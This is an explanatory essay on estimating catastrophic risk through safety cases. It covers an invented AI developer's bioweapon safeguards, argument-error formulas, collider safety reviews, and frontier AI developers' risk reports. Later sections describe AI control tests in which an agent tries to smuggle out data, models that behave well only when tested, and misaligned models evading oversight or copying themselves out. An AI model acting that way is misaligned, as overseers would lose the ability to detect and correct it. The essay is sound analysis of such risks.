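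The researchers never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond their sample. Going from 3,000 tests to a billion conversations would take more than five. They expect the method to extend that far, but nobody has checked. They also drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source, and their simulated attackers did not adapt. The method therefore addresses the problem of scale but not the other problems in the previous section. It may be most useful in a safety case as a warning. If the forecast curve rises steeply, a test without failures is weak evidence of safety, and the developer has a chance to fix the problem before release.

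### Testing an earlier step

Nobody can run a trial to see whether a model leads to mass death, but a developer can test an earlier step that the harm depends on, such as how far attackers get once they have dangerous help.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of part of this step. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had minimal laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they had 39 four-hour sessions in a working laboratory to attempt five tasks that imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the product. All could use the internet, and 77, chosen at random, could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial resembled a case in which some of a developer's safeguards had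 already failed.

Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The models may still have made a difference. So few people finished that even if the models had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have detected it only about 36% of the time. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them.

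There were signs of a modest benefit elsewhere. People with models did better on four of the five tasks, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In cell culture, 69% succeeded with models and 55% without, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. Pooling data from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Unlike the developer's bound, this interval is a statement of probability, but the team chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

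The developer could estimate that a model from mid-2025 improves a novice's chances at one laboratory task by a factor of 1.4, or 2.6 to be cautious. Either figure would be much harder to justify for a whole attack. The participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and did not carry their work from one task to the next. Attackers might have some training and could work for longer than eight weeks. Models have also improved a good deal since mid-2025. Hong and colleagues say that their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate.

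Still, the trial corrected some expectations. The models had scored very well on written biology tests, and experts and superforecasters had predicted that 27% of the people using them would complete the core tasks. But the models often gave wrong genetic sequences that novices couldn't recognise as wrong, and both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A developer that relies on written tests alone may therefore overestimate how much its model helps a novice. A developer that argues its model is too weak to cause harm will need a new trial when the model improves.

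### Does humanity's survival count as a clean test?

Humans have existed for about 200,000 years without going extinct. If each year counts as a test, the rule of three puts the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes below about 1 in 67,000. Some researchers object that survival is the only result anyone could have observed, since extinction would leave nobody to record it.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) named this problem in *Anthropic Shadow*. In their example, a huge volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a given period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving one. Among 1,000 such planets, about 500 would have no eruption, and about 50 of the other 500 would still have people afterwards. So 50 of the 550 inhabited planets, or 1 in 11, would have an eruption in their past. People who took that as the true rate would underestimate the probability of an eruption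 by a factor of 5.5. For events that nobody could survive, Ćirković and colleagues conclude that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) argues that this overlooks the evidence from survival itself, which is more likely where the danger is low. If 1,000 dangerous planets each have a 50% chance of a fatal eruption in each period, and 1,000 calm ones each have a 10% chance, then after ten periods about one dangerous planet and 349 calm ones will still have people. None of those people could have found a fatal eruption in their past, but nearly all of them live on calm planets. Thomas shows that these two effects cancel out, so people with a long enough record can use the observed rate of eruptions without correcting for their own survival.

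Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies Earth from a safe distance. The Martian could have seen humanity die out, so survivorship bias does not distort her evidence, and she can estimate the risk in the ordinary way. People on Earth know the same facts about Earth's history, and Thomas sees no reason for them to reach a different answer just because they live there.

His argument relies on a view about how to reason from one's own existence, which he expects some philosophers to dispute. But his argument seems stronger than the case for a shadow, which treats evidence as worthless because no one could have observed the alternative. The weight of the evidence depends on how probable it would be if the risk were high.

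The dispute makes little difference to a safety case for a new technology. The hypothetical developer's claim concerns an event that kills 1,000 or more people, and the dispute hardly affects it because nearly everyone would survive to record such an event. The developer's problem is the short record. About 80 years without a nuclear war give an upper bound of nearly 4% on the annual probability of one. People have used capable chatbots widely for about four years, and four years without an AI catastrophe give an upper bound of 53%.

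## Allowing for the chance that the argument is wrong

The invented AI developer puts its yearly risk at 2 in 100,000, and its tests support that figure. But the figure holds only if the developer has listed the right steps, tested against realistic attacks and calculated correctly. An argument error is a flaw in the theory, model, assumptions or calculation behind a risk estimate. Few reviewers would put the chance of such an error as low as 2 in 100,000.

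Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how to include this possibility. Let X stand for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. A risk report gives only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. The full probability is:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

In one example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. Multiplying these gives a one in a million chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens, which is a thousand times the report's figure. Even if a report claims to prove a catastrophe impossible, it rules out the catastrophe only if its argument is sound, so the risk from a flawed argument remains.

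A flaw could also mean the report overstates the risk. Ord and colleagues accept this for ordinary risks, but when a report gives an extremely low probability, nearly any other value is higher. Allowing for a flaw also matters much less for ordinary risks, where it might change an estimate from 10% to 10.001%.

### The developer's total

Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 5% chance that the developer's argument is wrong, and that the yearly risk is 1% if so:

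95% × 2 in 100,000 + 5% × 1% ≈ 5 in 10,000 a year

That is five times the developer's limit of 1 in 10,000, and about 96% of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. Better test results would hardly change the total unless they also made the reviewer more confident in the argument. If the 1% is right, the claim holds only if the chance that the argument is wrong is below about 0.8%.

Both of the reviewer's inputs are judgements. The 1% would be right if the safeguards stopped only half of the two attempts expected each year and each failure had a 1% chance of leading to catastrophe. Some errors would be much milder, such as the shared weakness that the developer first overlooked, which raised its estimate only to 2 in 10,000. Others could be worse, for example if attackers were far more numerous or more skilled than the developer thought. The reviewer has to average over all these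 possible errors.

The table shows the total yearly risk per 100,000 for several pairs of judgements. The developer's limit is 10.

| Chance that the argument is wrong | 0.1% yearly risk if wrong | 1% yearly risk if wrong | 10% yearly risk if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.5 | 7 | 52 |
| 1% | 3 | 12 | 102 |
| 5% | 7 | 52 | 502 |

The developer can lower the total risk either by making an error in its argument less likely or by limiting the damage an error would do, perhaps by offering the model only to vetted customers at first. If the reviewer won't accept an estimate below 5% for the chance of error, the developer has to show that the yearly risk would stay under about 0.16% even if its main argument were wrong.

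### How often arguments fail

Ord and colleagues looked for evidence on how often scientific arguments are flawed. Journals in a large biomedical database had retracted about 6 papers in 100,000. According to a statistical model, the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Even that higher rate would exclude flaws that nobody noticed. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained mistakes, mostly in rounding or copying. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1% to 2% of the time, even though patients' lives may depend on them.

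None of these figures is the error rate for safety cases. Many errors in published papers don't change the conclusion, and a good safety case gets more checking than most papers. But a developer has a commercial reason to reach a particular answer. Still, the figures suggest that a reviewer should have a good reason before putting the chance of a serious error below 0.8%.

To make the chance of error easier to judge, Ord and colleagues divide an argument into theory, model and calculation. To predict whether an asteroid will hit Earth, for example, an astronomer might take Newton's mechanics as the theory. The model specifies which planets to include and where everything is now, and the calculation works out the paths. The argument is sound only if all three are good enough for the purpose:

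P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, if the theory is) × P(calculation correct)

NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because of a calculation error. One program used imperial units where another expected metric ones. Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age was wrong because of an error of theory. He calculated how long the planet would have taken to cool and got 20 to 40 million years, while the true age is about 4.5 billion. Nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the Earth from inside.

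The developer's theory includes the assumption that its AI model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Its risk model sets out the steps from an attempted attack to a catastrophe, and its calculation includes the software that scores the tests. If a reviewer gives the theory and the risk model each a 98% chance of being good enough, and the calculation a 99% chance, the whole argument has about a 95% chance of being sound. Perfecting the calculation would reduce the chance of error only from 5% to 4%. To get that chance below 0.8%, the developer would have to improve the theory and the risk model as well.

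### Two calculations about nuclear weapons

Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, scientists at Los Alamos considered whether a nuclear explosion could start a chain reaction that would burn up the atmosphere or the oceans. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller set out the case against this in a 1946 report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*. They calculated that heated air would radiate energy away faster than reactions between nitrogen nuclei could supply it.

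The physicist Adrian Kent writes in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) that Konopinski and his colleagues convincingly ruled out the chain reaction in their report, but also admitted a "distant probability" that burning might spread in some more complicated way. They wanted further work because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. They gave no figure for the probability of disaster.

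In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the bomb project. She reported that he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Kent could not see how anyone could have calculated such a number, so in 2000 he asked Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem at Los Alamos. Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had probably made the figure up and that it was far too large. Readers of the interview could not check the figure, because Compton gave no argument for it.

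Eight years after the ignition report, on 1 March 1954, the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test in the Marshall Islands produced an explosion of 15 megatons. Its designers had predicted 4 to 8. Ord and colleagues classify this as an error in the model. The designers understood the general theory but left out the contribution of lithium-7, a form of lithium in the bomb's fuel, which turned out to supply most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

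These were experts in a mature science who knew that lives were at stake, and their prediction was still too low by a factor of two to four. The AI developer's estimate is a fifth of its limit, so the risk would stay under the limit even if the estimate were wrong by that much. But the shared weakness among its safeguards, which made the risk ten times higher, would put it over the limit.

### What the Moon's survival shows

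In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which would smash gold nuclei together. Some people feared that it might create strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter containing many strange quarks. A stable strangelet with a negative charge could attract ordinary nuclei and turn them into more strange matter until it had consumed the Earth. Public worry grew after the physicist Frank Wilczek discussed strangelets in *Scientific American*. Brookhaven's director then asked Wilczek and three other physicists to review the danger.

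Jaffe, Busza and colleagues relied mainly on theory in the revised version of *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. They expected small strangelets to be unstable, and any stable ones to have a positive charge, which would make them harmless. They also noted that the collisions would be very hot, and repeated a comparison of making a strangelet there to making an ice cube in a furnace.

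They supported this with evidence from cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been hitting the Moon for about 5 billion years. In that time, iron nuclei have struck iron in the Moon's surface about 10^28 times with at least the energy of an older Brookhaven accelerator. Jaffe and colleagues assumed that only one strangelet in a million would come to rest in lunar soil without breaking up. That leaves 10^22 collisions that could have destroyed the Moon. Because the Moon still exists, a single collision probably has no more than about a 1 in 10^22 chance of producing a dangerous strangelet. RHIC would make 2 × 10^11 collisions in ten years, so its total risk should be below about 2 in 100 billion.

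This bound assumes that iron collisions at lower energy are equivalent to gold collisions at RHIC. Nuclei as heavy as gold and high energies are both rare in cosmic rays, so there is less evidence from collisions that closely match RHIC's.

| Collisions on the Moon that count as similar | Bound on RHIC's risk over ten years |
|---|---|
| Iron on iron, at the older accelerator's energy | 2 in 100 billion |
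| Nuclei as heavy as gold on iron, at the older accelerator's energy | 2 in a million |
| Iron on iron, at RHIC's energy | 1 in 100,000 |
| Nuclei as heavy as gold on iron, at RHIC's energy | No useful bound |

Jaffe and colleagues preferred the first row because theory suggests that strangelets form more easily at lower energies, so even their evidence from the Moon depends partly on theory.

Speed was also a problem. When a cosmic ray hits the stationary Moon, the products of the collision tend to keep moving at nearly the speed of light, and a strangelet moving that fast would probably break up. At RHIC, two beams meet head-on and could leave a strangelet almost at rest. If collisions made only strangelets that would be slow at RHIC but fast on the Moon, the Moon's survival would be no evidence that RHIC was safe.

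Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (*Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, 1999) avoided this problem by considering cosmic rays that hit each other head-on in space. Any slow strangelets produced would drift among the gas that forms new stars and later destroy those stars in explosions resembling supernovae. Astronomers see too few supernovae for this to happen often, which gave an upper bound on the risk of 2 in 100 million over RHIC's ten years.

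Jaffe and colleagues pointed out that this argument also had a gap, because a strangelet might last long enough to start consuming the Earth but decay in the millions of years before a star formed. They thought this scenario highly contrived, but conceded that there was "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit" on the danger.

### Kent's criticism of the RHIC bounds

Dar and colleagues concluded that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Kent pointed out that their upper bound allows an average of one dangerous strangelet in that time, in which case RHIC would more likely than not destroy the Earth.

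Kent's main criticism was that the bounds were too weak for a disaster on this scale. With 6 billion people alive at the time, a risk of 2 in 100 million corresponds to 120 expected deaths, and a risk of 1 in 100,000 to 60,000. He argued that nobody would have approved the experiment if it were certain to kill 120 people. Alvaro de Rújula, one of the physicists behind the lower figure, called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. But a board that ignores the number of deaths would treat human extinction the same as an accident that kills one person.

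The first version of the Brookhaven report described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, the revised report omitted such comments and took no position on what risk was acceptable. Kent complained that the laboratory had gained approval partly because of the original wording and, as far as he knew, never sought approval again after the revision.

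The figure of 120 deaths is an upper bound on the average number RHIC would cause, not Kent's estimate of it, and he accepted that the true risk was zero if current theory was right. His criticism applies to anyone who treats the bounds as enough by themselves. The Brookhaven bounds, which come from the Moon's survival, are also weaker than they look. Each allows for an average of one dangerous strangelet over the Moon's lifetime, which the Moon would have a 37% chance of surviving. By the rule of three, a 95% upper bound would be three times as high.

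In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), Kent observed that scientists often ignore a hypothesis with a 1% chance of being right, because it isn't worth their time. But when they are judging whether an experiment could destroy the world, even a one-in-a-million chance of error is too large to ignore. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in the argument from supernovae. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of containing one, which is over 100,000 times the risk it claimed to establish.

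Kent's 2003 paper about other people's carelessness with numbers also contained a mistake. He had accidentally doubled one of the Brookhaven bounds. The mistake didn't affect his conclusion, but he corrected it only in 2015, after a reader queried the figures.

### How the LHC reports closed gaps

The Brookhaven physicists had also considered black holes and called the conditions for making one in a collider "a pipe dream" for the foreseeable future. Johnson recounts that two teams of theorists showed in 2001 that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), then under construction at CERN near Geneva, might make tiny black holes if space has extra dimensions. CERN's 2003 safety report said that these black holes would evaporate almost at once by giving off Hawking radiation. But nobody had observed this radiation, and in 2004 a pioneer of the theory questioned it.

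CERN's new safety report, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), began with the number of natural collisions. More than 3 × 10^22 cosmic rays with at least the LHC's collision energy have hit the Earth since it formed, equivalent to about 100,000 complete LHC programmes. By the rule of three, the Earth's survival alone would leave an upper bound of 3 in 100,000 on the chance of catastrophe per programme, or nearly 200,000 expected deaths. The Sun, with 10,000 times the Earth's surface area, has survived the equivalent of a billion programmes, and the many other stars add far more.

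Speed was still a problem because a black hole made by a cosmic ray could pass straight through the Earth or the Sun, while one made at the LHC might be slow enough to stay inside the Earth. Giddings and Mangano (2008) dealt with this in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* by assuming in turn that each of their reasons for thinking the LHC safe was wrong.

The safety case first gave several theoretical reasons to expect tiny black holes to evaporate, then covered the possibility that they do not. Most would carry an electric charge, because the quarks that formed them do. Charged black holes made by cosmic rays would stop inside the Earth and the Sun, and both have survived.

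Next, Giddings and Mangano supposed that black holes could somehow lose their charge without evaporating. The outcome would then depend on the distance below which extra dimensions strengthen gravity. If that distance were less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole inside the Earth would grow so slowly that the Sun would die first. If it were more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs, the very dense remains of ordinary stars. White dwarfs would stop even fast, uncharged black holes, yet astronomers see many white dwarfs over a billion years old. The two ranges overlap and cover every possible distance.

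The two physicists also made cautious assumptions, using the fastest plausible growth in the Earth and the slowest in stars. They found further evidence in neutron stars, which are denser still, though that evidence depends more on what cosmic rays are made of.

Experiments at RHIC had meanwhile strengthened the case against strangelets. The theory that fitted collisions between gold nuclei also fitted collisions between copper nuclei, which are close in size to iron nuclei. This supported the earlier assumption that iron on the Moon was a fair comparison. Ellis and colleagues also planned to check the theory against the LHC's first thousand or so collisions between heavy nuclei.

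The 2008 work was much better than a single calculation ending in a small number, but outsiders had reason to want their own check. Four of the CERN report's five authors worked at CERN, and Mangano co-wrote both papers. Johnson quotes Ellis telling a magazine in 2010 that such reviews were "a foregone conclusion" because the cosmic-ray argument always settled the matter. Ellis may have been right about the physics, but someone who is sure of the answer may not search hard for a mistake.

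Both colliders have since run for years without a disaster. This is weak evidence that the safety arguments were sound, because even a 1 in 1,000 risk of disaster would very probably have given the same result. A more powerful collider would also need a new safety case. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) redid the analysis in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production* for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy.

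### If the argument is wrong, how likely is disaster?

Ord and colleagues did not think the 2008 report should settle the question of the LHC's safety. Suppose society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and that only one in 10,000 safety arguments of this quality contains a serious error. With 6.5 billion people at risk, the chance of disaster if the argument failed would have to be below 0.15% to stay within that limit. They thought it would be overly bold to assume such a low figure without a further argument.

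Jaffe and colleagues argued that a mistake in a proof of safety does not create a danger. Finding a way around the evidence from the Moon does not make dangerous strangelets any more likely to exist. If the disaster was very improbable before anyone wrote the safety report, it should remain so after someone finds a flaw in it. This seems right when the flaw is only in the evidence from the Moon or stars, but it is less reassuring when the flaw is in the theory that made the disaster seem improbable.

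The reply is much weaker for the AI developer. People have tried to make biological weapons, and the developer's own risk model describes how an AI model could help them. If its safeguards don't work, the harm could happen without any new physics. A 1% yearly risk is a plausible guess in that case, whereas for the LHC the equivalent figure might be far below 0.15%.

Another objection is that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can be certain that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause the disaster, so the two risks cancel out. That answer doesn't work for a collider, because physicists can describe how it might cause harm. But its benefits may offset some of the risk. Kent allows that the knowledge gained might one day save many lives.

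The formula also applies to the paper that proposed it. Ord and colleagues imagine a 90% chance that they are wrong and that readers should take risk reports at face value. The remaining 10% chance that they are right would still raise the one-in-a-billion risk in their example by a factor of 100, to about one in ten million.

### Why software needs 99.91% confidence

Software engineers have reached a similar result. In *Confidence: Its Role in Dependability Cases for Risk Assessment* (2007), Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright considered an expert who is fairly sure that a system's failure rate is below some value but can't say anything about the rate if that belief is wrong. The cautious assumption is that the system would then fail every time. If y is the claimed failure rate and x is the expert's doubt about it, the chance of failure on the next use is at most:

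(1 − x) × y + x

Suppose the expert wants to claim a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 and has evidence for 1 in 10,000. The doubt x can then be no more than about 0.0009, so the expert needs 99.91% confidence in the lower figure. Evidence for an even lower figure would hardly reduce the confidence required, which would still be 99.9% if the expert claimed that the system never failed.

This is the formula for argument error with P(X|not A) set to 1. That value is often too pessimistic, because a system that misses its target rarely fails every time. If the expert could show that the failure rate would not exceed 10% even if the system missed its target, 99.1% confidence would be enough.

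The AI developer can apply the same method to its safeguards. To keep the yearly risk within the limit, the safeguards can fail on at most 0.5% of attempts. If a reviewer is 95% sure that they fail on fewer than 0.1%, and we assume the worst case, that they always fail if the reviewer is wrong, the overall chance that an attempt gets through is about 5.1%. The yearly risk is then about 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit. Under this assumption, the reviewer would have to be about 99.6% sure for the risk to meet the limit. More tests without a failure could raise the reviewer's confidence, but only if the reviewer also believes that the tests resemble real attacks.

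### When a second argument helps

If an argument has a 5% chance of being wrong, adding a second argument can reduce the risk from that error. Suppose an outside team makes its own case for the developer's safeguards, using records of real attacks on similar safeguards. If each argument has a 5% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 0.25%. If either argument alone is enough to support the original estimate, the total risk falls from about 5 in 10,000 to 0.45 in 10,000, which is within the limit.

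The second argument doesn't have to be as precise as the first. Suppose it shows only that the safeguards fail on no more than 5% of attempts, which caps the yearly risk at 1 in 1,000. This still brings the total down to about 9 in 100,000, just inside the limit, because the second argument matters only when the first is wrong.

Shared assumptions can undo most of this benefit, just as a common-cause failure can defeat several safeguards. For example, both teams might rely on the developer's estimate that attackers have a 1% chance of success once they have dangerous help. Suppose each argument still has a 5% chance of error, but one percentage point of that comes from the chance that a shared assumption is wrong. Both arguments are then wrong about 1.2% of the time, and the claim fails again. The claim passes only if shared assumptions contribute no more than about 0.6 percentage points.

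Kent saw this problem at RHIC. Physicists had used theory to interpret the evidence from cosmic rays, so an error in the theory could weaken both. This matters because supporters of the experiment could say that the two were convincing together, even if neither was enough alone.

In the LHC case, by contrast, one link between the arguments strengthened the safety case. A black hole would lose its electric charge through a quantum effect closely related to the one that makes it evaporate. If physicists are wrong about evaporation, they are probably wrong about the loss of charge too. The black holes would then stay charged, and the survival of the Earth and the Sun would be good evidence that they are harmless. A reviewer should therefore ask how likely each argument is to fail, and also how the second would be affected if the first were wrong.

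Several reviews of the same argument may add less than they seem to. In 2007 one of the LHC's magnet units broke apart during a test because its designers had overlooked a simple imbalance of forces. Johnson quotes the director of Fermilab, the American laboratory that built the unit, saying that four engineering reviews had missed the mistake. Reviewers who start from the designer's drawings and assumptions can easily repeat the designer's errors.

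Ord and colleagues recommend having other people repeat the calculations, and having one team assess the risk while another tries to show that the danger is real. They also suggest checking whether the argument correctly predicts smaller and more common events. For example, the developer's first risk model assumed that the AI model would fail to refuse about 10% of dangerous requests, or around 300 of the 3,000 test attacks. If the AI model had answered 1,200 of them and the other safeguards had stopped every one, the test would still have ended with zero failures, but the developer would have known that part of its argument was wrong.

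## How frontier AI developers have argued about catastrophic risk

The invented developer accepts that its AI model could help someone make a biological weapon, so its case depends on safeguards. Real developers first made a simpler argument: their models were too weak to contribute to a catastrophe. That argument became harder to defend as the models improved. By 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were relying much more on monitoring, containment and their models' behavior, and outside reviewers had begun to check some of their claims.

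### Three arguments from 2024

*Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) lists the arguments a developer can make. An inability argument holds that a system is safe enough because it lacks the capability to cause the harm. A developer can also argue that safeguards would prevent the harm even if the system is capable of it, or that the system is trustworthy, meaning that it would not cause the harm even if it could. For systems far more capable than any in 2024, the paper adds the possibility of relying on AI advisers that have proved credible.

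Suppose the invented developer had no safeguards and relied on an inability argument alone. With two serious attempts a year and a 1% chance of catastrophe from each, a capable model would carry a yearly risk of 2%. To meet its limit of 1 in 10,000, the developer would have to be at least 99.5% sure that the model lacked the capability. That confidence may be reasonable for a weak model that fails even easy biology tests. But if the developer is only 90% sure that a better model lacks the capability, the yearly risk is 2 in 1,000, twenty times the limit.

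In an argument from safeguards, the developer can concede that the model is capable of catastrophic harm and argue that safeguards would prevent it. Some safeguards, such as the hypothetical developer's classifier, protect against misuse by users. Others, known as AI control, protect against the model itself in case it pursues aims that nobody gave it. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a sketch of a control safety case. In the sketch, a team makes an AI agent try to smuggle out secret data, and the developer measures how often the safeguards stop it. The developer then has to show that the team got the agent to use its full ability, and that the safeguards will work as well in real use as in the test.

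Trustworthiness is the hardest of the three to support. Good behaviour in tests is the obvious evidence, but a model that can distinguish tests from real use might behave well only in tests. The developer can also study the model's internal workings, or deliberately train a flawed model to see whether the tests detect the flaw.

A developer can combine these arguments. If the hypothetical developer is 90% sure its model lacks the capability, and its safeguards fail on no more than 0.1% of attempts, the yearly risk is about 2 in a million. This assumes the two arguments don't share a mistake. They may, because a team that underestimates what the model knows about biology may also build a classifier that misses some of that knowledge.

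### When a model stops failing the tests

An inability argument needs difficult tests that the model fails. In 2024, AISI researchers wrote a template for an inability argument about cyberattacks. The developer lists the ways an attack could happen, picks tasks that stand in for the hardest steps, and shows that the model cannot do them. Once a model can do the tasks, the developer needs harder ones or a different argument.

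In February 2026, Anthropic said its new model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risk (Anthropic, 2026). But it said that confidently ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. The policy required a written argument about misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developer did not intend, only after a model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, as it had promised to do for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

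OpenAI faced a similar problem in assessing the risk of cyberattacks. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) set two levels of capability. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and must have adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level could open up entirely new routes, and needs safeguards during development as well. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra, an unreleased model, might have Critical cyber capabilities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI had only preliminary evidence but applied its strictest controls to Astra.

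OpenAI had found that it could no longer rule out the capability in Astra, but it had not estimated how likely Astra was to cause a catastrophe. An inability argument fails once the capability can't be ruled out. The hypothetical developer's argument would fail in the same way as soon as the developer's doubt rose above 0.5%.

### A survey of 16 employees

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, introduced regular Risk Reports. In the first, Anthropic assessed several catastrophic risks based on what its models could do and the measures it had taken to limit the danger. One risk was that a model might automate scientific research, including AI research, and that dangerous technology might then advance faster than people could control it. Anthropic called this risk "very low" for Opus 4.6 and its less capable models.

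Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research in any field was very low because Opus 4.6 could not do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. It reasoned that AI research can serve as an early warning for other fields because it is the field Anthropic understands best. Opus 4.6 had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of its ability to work alone, so the main evidence that it could not do the researcher's job was a survey of 16 staff members.

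METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, examined this argument in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The most important survey question asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so all 16 respondents would have chosen it even if each had thought the chance was 40%.

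Five of the 16 participants at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic asked those five what they had meant, but did not follow up with the people whose answers implied less risk. Four then changed to the lowest answer, and the fifth never answered the question directly. Anthropic nevertheless reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on the five, though it had only summaries of the conversations. It also thought the survey's title and wording might have encouraged low answers, since Anthropic told staff that it would use the results to rule the threshold in or out.

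METR also found a gap in the reasoning, because AI could speed up research dramatically without fully replacing researchers. If models wrote all the code, ran every experiment and analysed the results while people chose the direction, progress might still become dangerously fast. Even a perfect survey about full automation would not have ruled this out. METR thought Anthropic was probably right to treat AI research as an early warning for other fields, but wanted an explicit argument for it.

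Despite all this, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without a credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field. METR also found Anthropic's unpublished material, including examples of the model's mistakes, useful but not sufficient. On the published evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. The evidence that persuaded METR came after the model's release, so Anthropic could not have used it to justify that decision.

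### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in the summer of 2026. On 24 July, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which describes the model and its test results, reported no new concerns. It repeated the "very low" rating given for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic considered at least as capable overall as Opus 5. Three weeks later, the company's second Risk Report raised the rating to "low". The report cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic kept the new rating in its system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

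This is a reasonable response to the possibility that an argument is wrong. Developers whose models surprise them should have less confidence in arguments that depend on predicting the models' behaviour, even if nobody has been badly hurt. But without numbers, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's estimate doubled or rose a hundredfold.

The August report's argument about misalignment covers models that Anthropic uses internally, including Model 2, which it did not plan to release. The report describes eight ways a misaligned model could help cause a catastrophe, such as undermining safety research, hiding flaws in code or copying itself to outside computers. Its most important claim, on which several others depend, is that the models are unlikely to be good at deliberately evading oversight. For example, Anthropic argues that severe misalignment is unlikely because it would probably have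 noticed signs of it in earlier models and did not. If models are better at concealment than Anthropic thinks, that evidence is much weaker, and so is the argument that monitoring would catch a harmful model in time.

Anthropic also disclosed a problem with its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. According to a security blog's reading of the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company failed to notice a gap in its classifiers for eleven months and rated that risk as worse after finding it. Tests cannot reveal such a gap if the classifier was running properly during them. In the invented developer's first risk model, where each safeguard failed independently 10% of the time, losing the classifier would let 1 attempt in 100 through instead of 1 in 1,000. That would raise the yearly risk to 2 in 10,000, twice the limit.

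Anthropic made a smaller correction to its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview three days after publishing it on 7 April. The revision clarified that the company's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, had tested one key component of the monitoring system rather than the whole system. A reviewer who read only the first version could easily have given the monitoring too much credit.

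### OpenAI's plans for safety cases

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. The company called safety cases "an aspirational north star we are building towards", as quoted in The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. It said that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

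Under OpenAI's proposed guidelines, a company should write a safety case before it starts a frontier training run, according to *OpenAI proposes safety guidelines for frontier AI training*, from the Chinese technology site ITHome. Several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, should review the safety case, and any one of them should be able to veto the run. The managers in charge of the run should be accountable for the safety case and any incident, and their performance reviews should reflect this. Individual vetoes make it harder for a majority to ignore one worried person. But all these people work for the company and may share its assumptions and its wish to go ahead.

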